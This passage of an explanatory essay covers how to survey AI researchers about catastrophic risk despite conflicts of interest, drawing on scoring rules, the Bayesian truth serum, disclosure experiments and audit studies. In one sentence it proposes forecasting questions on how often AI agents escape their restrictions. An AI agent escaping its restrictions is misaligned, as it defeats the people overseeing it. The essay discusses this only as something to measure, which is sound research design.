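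People may also be franker about their colleagues than about themselves. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* describes a survey of PhD candidates, 31% of whom admitted to gift authorship (naming someone as an author who did not earn it). They estimated that 40% of their colleagues did the same, but that only 42% of those would admit it. If that last estimate is right, the true share is 31% divided by 42%, or nearly three quarters. A more conservative calculation gave 46%.

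A survey of AI researchers could likewise ask what share of their colleagues privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, and how many of those would say so publicly. This would be better evidence than one former employee's account of what executives say in private. But colleagues can misjudge each other, and the two estimates for gift authorship differ widely. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys about what people would choose, found that very few had used indirect questioning.

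Anonymity is less useful to an employee who reports a specific danger, because the details may reveal who they are, so that employee needs legal protection. In 2025 California passed a law that forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. Other companies can still refuse to hire someone whose job is protected by such a law.

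### Keeping track of who is answering

A fixed panel prevents newcomers from changing the average, but the average can still shift if worried members drop out more often than the rest. Researchers should therefore measure changes only among people who answered both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this at the Harvard event, where 129 people completed the first survey and 113 the second. The comparison covers only the 89 people whose two responses the researchers could match.

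A fixed panel also goes out of date during a boom, because it leaves out everyone who entered the field after it was formed. Organisers can recruit a new group each year, report its answers separately, and give each type of employer a constant weight in the overall average.

A survey can compare forecasts by employer only if it includes enough people from each. The Forecasting Research Institute compared early forecasts of AI progress by the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so these results are weak evidence about the people with the most at stake.

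A person's employer is a poor measure of their stake in AI, since a professor may own AI shares or depend on a company for data. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) classed 39% of the papers that a leading economics journal published between 2019 and 2023 as potentially conflicted. Surveys should ask directly about shares, consulting, grants and access to data or models.

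### Asking about the scenario and the harm separately

Before 2008, analysts estimated reasonably well how large subprime losses would be if house prices fell, but they thought such a fall very unlikely. A single question about expected losses would have hidden that mistake. Researchers surveying experts on AI safety can look for a similar mistake by asking separately how likely a scenario is and how much harm it would cause.

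METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main scenario was a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
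| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed AI could do month-long research projects. They still disagreed widely about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. More evidence about the speed of AI progress would therefore not have settled their disagreement about its consequences.

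Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, and the groups also understood the scenario differently. Experts generally took it to imply human-level AI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. Questions like these need to describe what the AI can do as well as how fast it is improving.

Separating the questions makes it easier to correct an estimate that neglects a risk, though it doesn't correct the estimate by itself. Suppose an expert gives a scenario a 2% chance and thinks it would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time, for a risk of 0.6%. A reader with good evidence that the scenario's chance is 20% can replace the 2%, keep the expert's 30%, and get 6%.

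### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters so that they do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A common one penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 20% chance, and the organisers multiply the penalty by $100.

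| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $81 | $1 | $17 |
| 20% | $64 | $4 | $16 |
| 30% | $49 | $9 | $17 |

The honest report has the lowest average penalty. Misreporting by 10 points in either direction costs an extra $1, and the general formula is:

average cost of misreporting = k × (report − belief)²

Here k is 100. Suppose the expert also gains from sounding calm, perhaps because it pleases an employer, and earns *c* dollars for each unit of understated risk. The most profitable understatement is then *c*/(2k). If *c* is 20, that is 0.1, so an expert who believes the risk is 20% will report 10%, which earns $2 and costs $1. The organisers would have to raise k to 1,000 to reduce the understatement to one percentage point.

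If a boom doubles *c* to 40 and the survey's reward, *k*, stays the same, the expert will report 0%. A panel with constant rewards could therefore record a steep fall in risk estimates even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Anonymity reduces *c*, and is usually cheaper than raising *k* because survey organizers can't pay experts as much as an AI company can.

Neither method corrects a bias that people sincerely hold. The formula also assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that honesty may not be the best strategy for people who dislike gambling.

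Squared penalties are also too weak for very small probabilities. With k at 100, someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses less than a cent on average. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this score, the same misreport would cost about $1.41 on average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. Forecasters who give an event zero probability get an infinitely bad score if it happens, so organisers who pay money need to set a minimum probability.

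### Questions that nobody can score in time

Nobody could pay forecasters after human extinction, and promising to pay them if it doesn't happen would encourage them to understate the risk. Lehmann gives the example of someone who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and is paid afterwards. The forecaster will receive the money only if the firm survives, so they do best financially by answering zero, whatever they believe.

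Organisers can instead score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The 2022 tournament that asked about human extinction had 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI had been about eight times the superforecasters', but their short-term records gave little reason to prefer either group's estimate.

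Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on questions about existential risk is slow and good proxies are hard to find. Someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores knows about AI progress but may know little about whether people can control the resulting systems. Questions about how often AI agents escape their restrictions would probably be more relevant.

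Another approach is to pay people for predicting other people's answers. Lehmann describes a trial in which Karger and co-authors had 1,284 people make ten forecasts. They paid one group according to what happened and another according to how closely they matched superforecasters' predictions, while a third group had no reward for accuracy. The group paid to match superforecasters was more accurate than the third group and almost as accurate as the group paid on outcomes. But the superforecasters were themselves trying to predict real outcomes. If two panels of AI experts predicted each other's extinction estimates, neither panel's answers would be tied to real outcomes in this way.

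Rewards for agreement also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, someone labelling a picture recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx", because other people are more likely to write that. An employee who had seen an alarming test result inside an AI company would have the same reason to ignore it when answering, so the survey would create its own reputational herding.

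People may even coordinate on false answers. Gao and co-authors paid online workers for matching each other's reports in a repeated game, and the workers soon settled on false reports that paid better. Workers on fixed pay were more honest. However, the game made honesty effortless and collusion unusually easy, so experts making difficult forecasts might report more honestly.

### The Bayesian truth serum

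In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which tries to reward honesty without rewarding mere agreement. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how many others will choose each answer. They earn a reward for accurate predictions, plus a score for their own answer:

score = log(actual share choosing the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Answers score well when they are "surprisingly common" (*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, 2013). Suppose 40% of researchers say that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, but the average prediction among all researchers was that only 25% would. Each researcher in the 40% scores log(40/25), or 0.47, and each of the others scores log(60/75), or −0.22.

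Scoring answers higher when they are more common than the group predicted favours honesty, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried researcher will expect worry to be more common than the group predicts, and will therefore expect the honest answer to score well.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked thousands of people to flip coins privately and paid them a cent for every head they reported. The control group reported 43% tails, below the expected 50%. A group told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the best scores would earn a bonus reported 47%. In a similar experiment with dice, also showing people their scores did not significantly improve honesty. The announcement apparently mattered more than the scoring formula, and Lehmann calls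 this the "intimidation method".

The method can work well. In one study that Lehmann reviews, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. When the researchers told people that honest answers would earn more, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another study, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the same announcement reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%. The announcement worked only on women and inexperienced respondents. This is discouraging for surveys of AI researchers, because only about one in ten of the researchers Grace and colleagues approached in 2023 were women.

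*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec's serum also loses power when people already know how common each answer is. AI researchers have had years to read about their profession's median risk estimate. The guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward also holds only if other people are honest, and AI researchers can work this out. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and does not yet recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business.

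### A panel question that people misread

Making a question easier to score can make it harder to understand. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described AI's recent development. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers noticed the mistake.

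Suppose a member thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. Their best prediction is:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

Someone certain that progress would not be rapid, but who expected 35% of the panel to say it had been, would give the same answer. At least one panel member later admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

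The Institute had a good reason to ask how the panel would vote, because people in 2030 can count votes even if they disagree about whether progress was rapid. But it would have been safer to ask first for the probability of rapid progress and then, as a separate question for scoring, how the panel would vote.

### Telling readers about the conflict

If organisers can't remove a bias, they can at least disclose to readers the interests that might have caused it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such disclosure helps. In the experiment, 147 students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to the estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned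 more when the estimate was too high.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice, or felt that it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Individual answers were less accurate with disclosure than without it. Their average was very close to the jars' true average of $18.16, but only because the higher suggestions offset people's tendency to underestimate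 the value of the coins.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated house prices with better information and kept the same partner for four rounds. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly. But it also raised conflicted advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. The effects on pay were similar to those in the first experiment.

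Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well disclosure works. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

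Readers say they heavily discount experts with conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and, according to Chicago Booth, about 1,500 other Americans. Each person rated how much they believed nine research findings, then learned of a possible conflict of interest behind each one. Their trust fell by 28% on average. After adjusting for the fact that some had presumably suspected conflicts from the start, Barrios and colleagues estimated that a conflicted paper changes a reader's beliefs 39% less than an independent one. If an independent study would lower someone's estimate of a risk from 10% to 5%, a conflicted one would lower it only to about 7%.

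Trust fell only slightly more for a $1 million consulting fee (44%) than for a $10,000 one (37%). Control over the research mattered more than the size of the payment. Trust fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it had waived that right. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. Only 2% of them thought that academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly.

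Asking people directly how a conflict of interest changes their opinion may prompt them to report a larger discount than they would apply in practice. The coin-jar estimators, who had money at stake, discounted too little. Readers of AI risk estimates may not know which way to adjust them, because some company researchers are more worried than academics.

Disclosure of financial stakes is more clearly useful to survey organisers than to readers, because organisers can compare the answers of respondents with different stakes. Respondents can disclose their shares to the organisers in confidence, so they have no reason to exaggerate to overcome readers' suspicion.

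### Leaving out people with a stake

Some health bodies exclude experts with conflicts of interest from their decisions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer lets them advise its panels as "invited specialists", but they can't draft the sections that interpret cancer data or vote on whether something causes cancer.

Whether exclusion improves an estimate depends partly on how many experts are available. Suppose insiders' estimates are 3 points too low on average, with a random error of 2 points. Outsiders are right on average, but know less, so their random error is 6 points. If the random errors are independent, then:

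average squared error = shared error² + random error² ÷ number of experts

| | One expert | Average of 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 13 | 9.2 |
| Outsiders | 36 | 1.8 |
| Outsiders who also share a 4-point error | 52 | 17.8 |

A government that wants one adviser should choose an insider, despite the bias. If it wants a panel of 20, it should choose outsiders, because their random errors mostly cancel out. But insiders are better in both cases if the outsiders share a large enough error, for instance because none of them has seen the newest models. This is a real danger in AI because companies test their models long before releasing them.

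The cancer agency's compromise would work fairly well for AI. Company researchers could present what they know and answer questions, and a panel of people without a stake could then estimate the probabilities. The panel would also need access to the underlying test results, since insiders could otherwise mislead it by leaving out unfavorable ones.

### Who hires the evaluator

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators can shop for a favourable one, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. The best experimental evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

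*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories for two years. For 233 factories chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent experts to repeat 20% of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

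Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had probably not taken any. Auditors under the new system reported much more accurately, and the factories responded by polluting less. In another part of the experiment, government inspectors visited some factories four times a year instead of twice. They found more violations, but those factories did not pollute significantly less.

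The experiment introduced the main reforms together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. An AI regulator could copy them all by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning evaluators from an approved list and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. But accuracy bonuses would be hard to award for some AI tests, because two competent teams might disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a chimney.

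Even evaluators who refuse developers' money may depend on developers for early access to models. A developer could give less access to evaluators who criticise it, so a regulator would need to guarantee evaluators' access as well as their pay. Barrios and colleagues' results also suggest that readers will distrust an evaluation if the developer can block it. A sensible rule would let developers remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details from a report, but not decide whether it is published.

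### A survey that could separate the causes

To find out whether investment is changing experts' estimates of hazards from AI, a government could survey 200 researchers at frontier AI companies, 200 academic AI researchers, and a comparison group of 200 people who understand the technical news but have little to gain from AI, such as statisticians and safety engineers in other industries. The organisers should choose people at random from public lists, such as the author lists of conference papers and companies' technical reports. They should keep surveying people who change jobs, and report each year's newcomers' answers separately.

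The invitation should not mention risk. AI Impacts described its 2023 survey as being about "the future of AI progress". It also compared the people who took part with those who didn't, and found that women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, a method that might have caught the confusion over the panel's vote.

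Every year, the survey would ask in the same words:

- How likely is AI progress to be rapid, by a definition that the survey provides?
- How likely is AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and if it isn't?
- What is the overall chance of such a catastrophe?
- What share of your colleagues privately put that chance at 10% or more, and what share of those would say so publicly?
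- What will happen on several measures that the organisers can check within a year, such as losses from cybercrime?

The answer to the third question should agree with the answers to the first two. If it doesn't, the organisers can ask the respondent to reconsider. Only the last question would carry a reward for accuracy. Questions about respondents' stakes would come at the end so that they can't influence the other answers. They would cover employers, AI shares and whether a company can take them back, consulting, grants (including those for safety research), and any agreement that limits what the respondent may say.

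To measure how much people hold back in public, the organisers could recruit participants willing to have their answers published under their names, then tell a random half that their answers will be published this way and promise the other half anonymity. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate the gap between what people say publicly and what they believe, though people who accept these terms are probably more outspoken than most.

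The organisers should also spread the survey over the same few months each year. At the Harvard event, about an hour of talk and discussion moved the median estimate of existential risk from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. A survey that followed a famous researcher's resignation could be similarly unrepresentative.

Suppose 30 of the academics join AI companies within two years, and nobody drops out. These are invented average answers to the question about catastrophe if progress is rapid:

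| | First survey | Two years later | Change | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 8% | 6% | −2 | −1 |
| Academics who stayed | 9% | 8% | −1 | 0 |
| Academics who joined companies | 9% | 3% | −6 | −5 |
| Comparison group | 7% | 6% | −1 | – |

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the last column is about 2 points for company researchers and 4 points for the academics who joined them. The company researchers' result could easily be chance, but the movers' result probably isn't. Their new jobs may have changed what they believed or what they were willing to say, and the anonymity experiment would help show which. They may also have taken the jobs because they were already becoming less worried. Annual surveys would show whether their estimates began to fall before they moved.

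The organisers should publish the questions and their planned analysis before seeing any answers. Afterwards they should publish the median, mean and spread for each group, the number of people who dropped out, and an overall average with fixed weights. The government running the survey may have a preferred answer, particularly if it is counting on AI for economic growth, so the contract should require the organisers to publish whatever they find.
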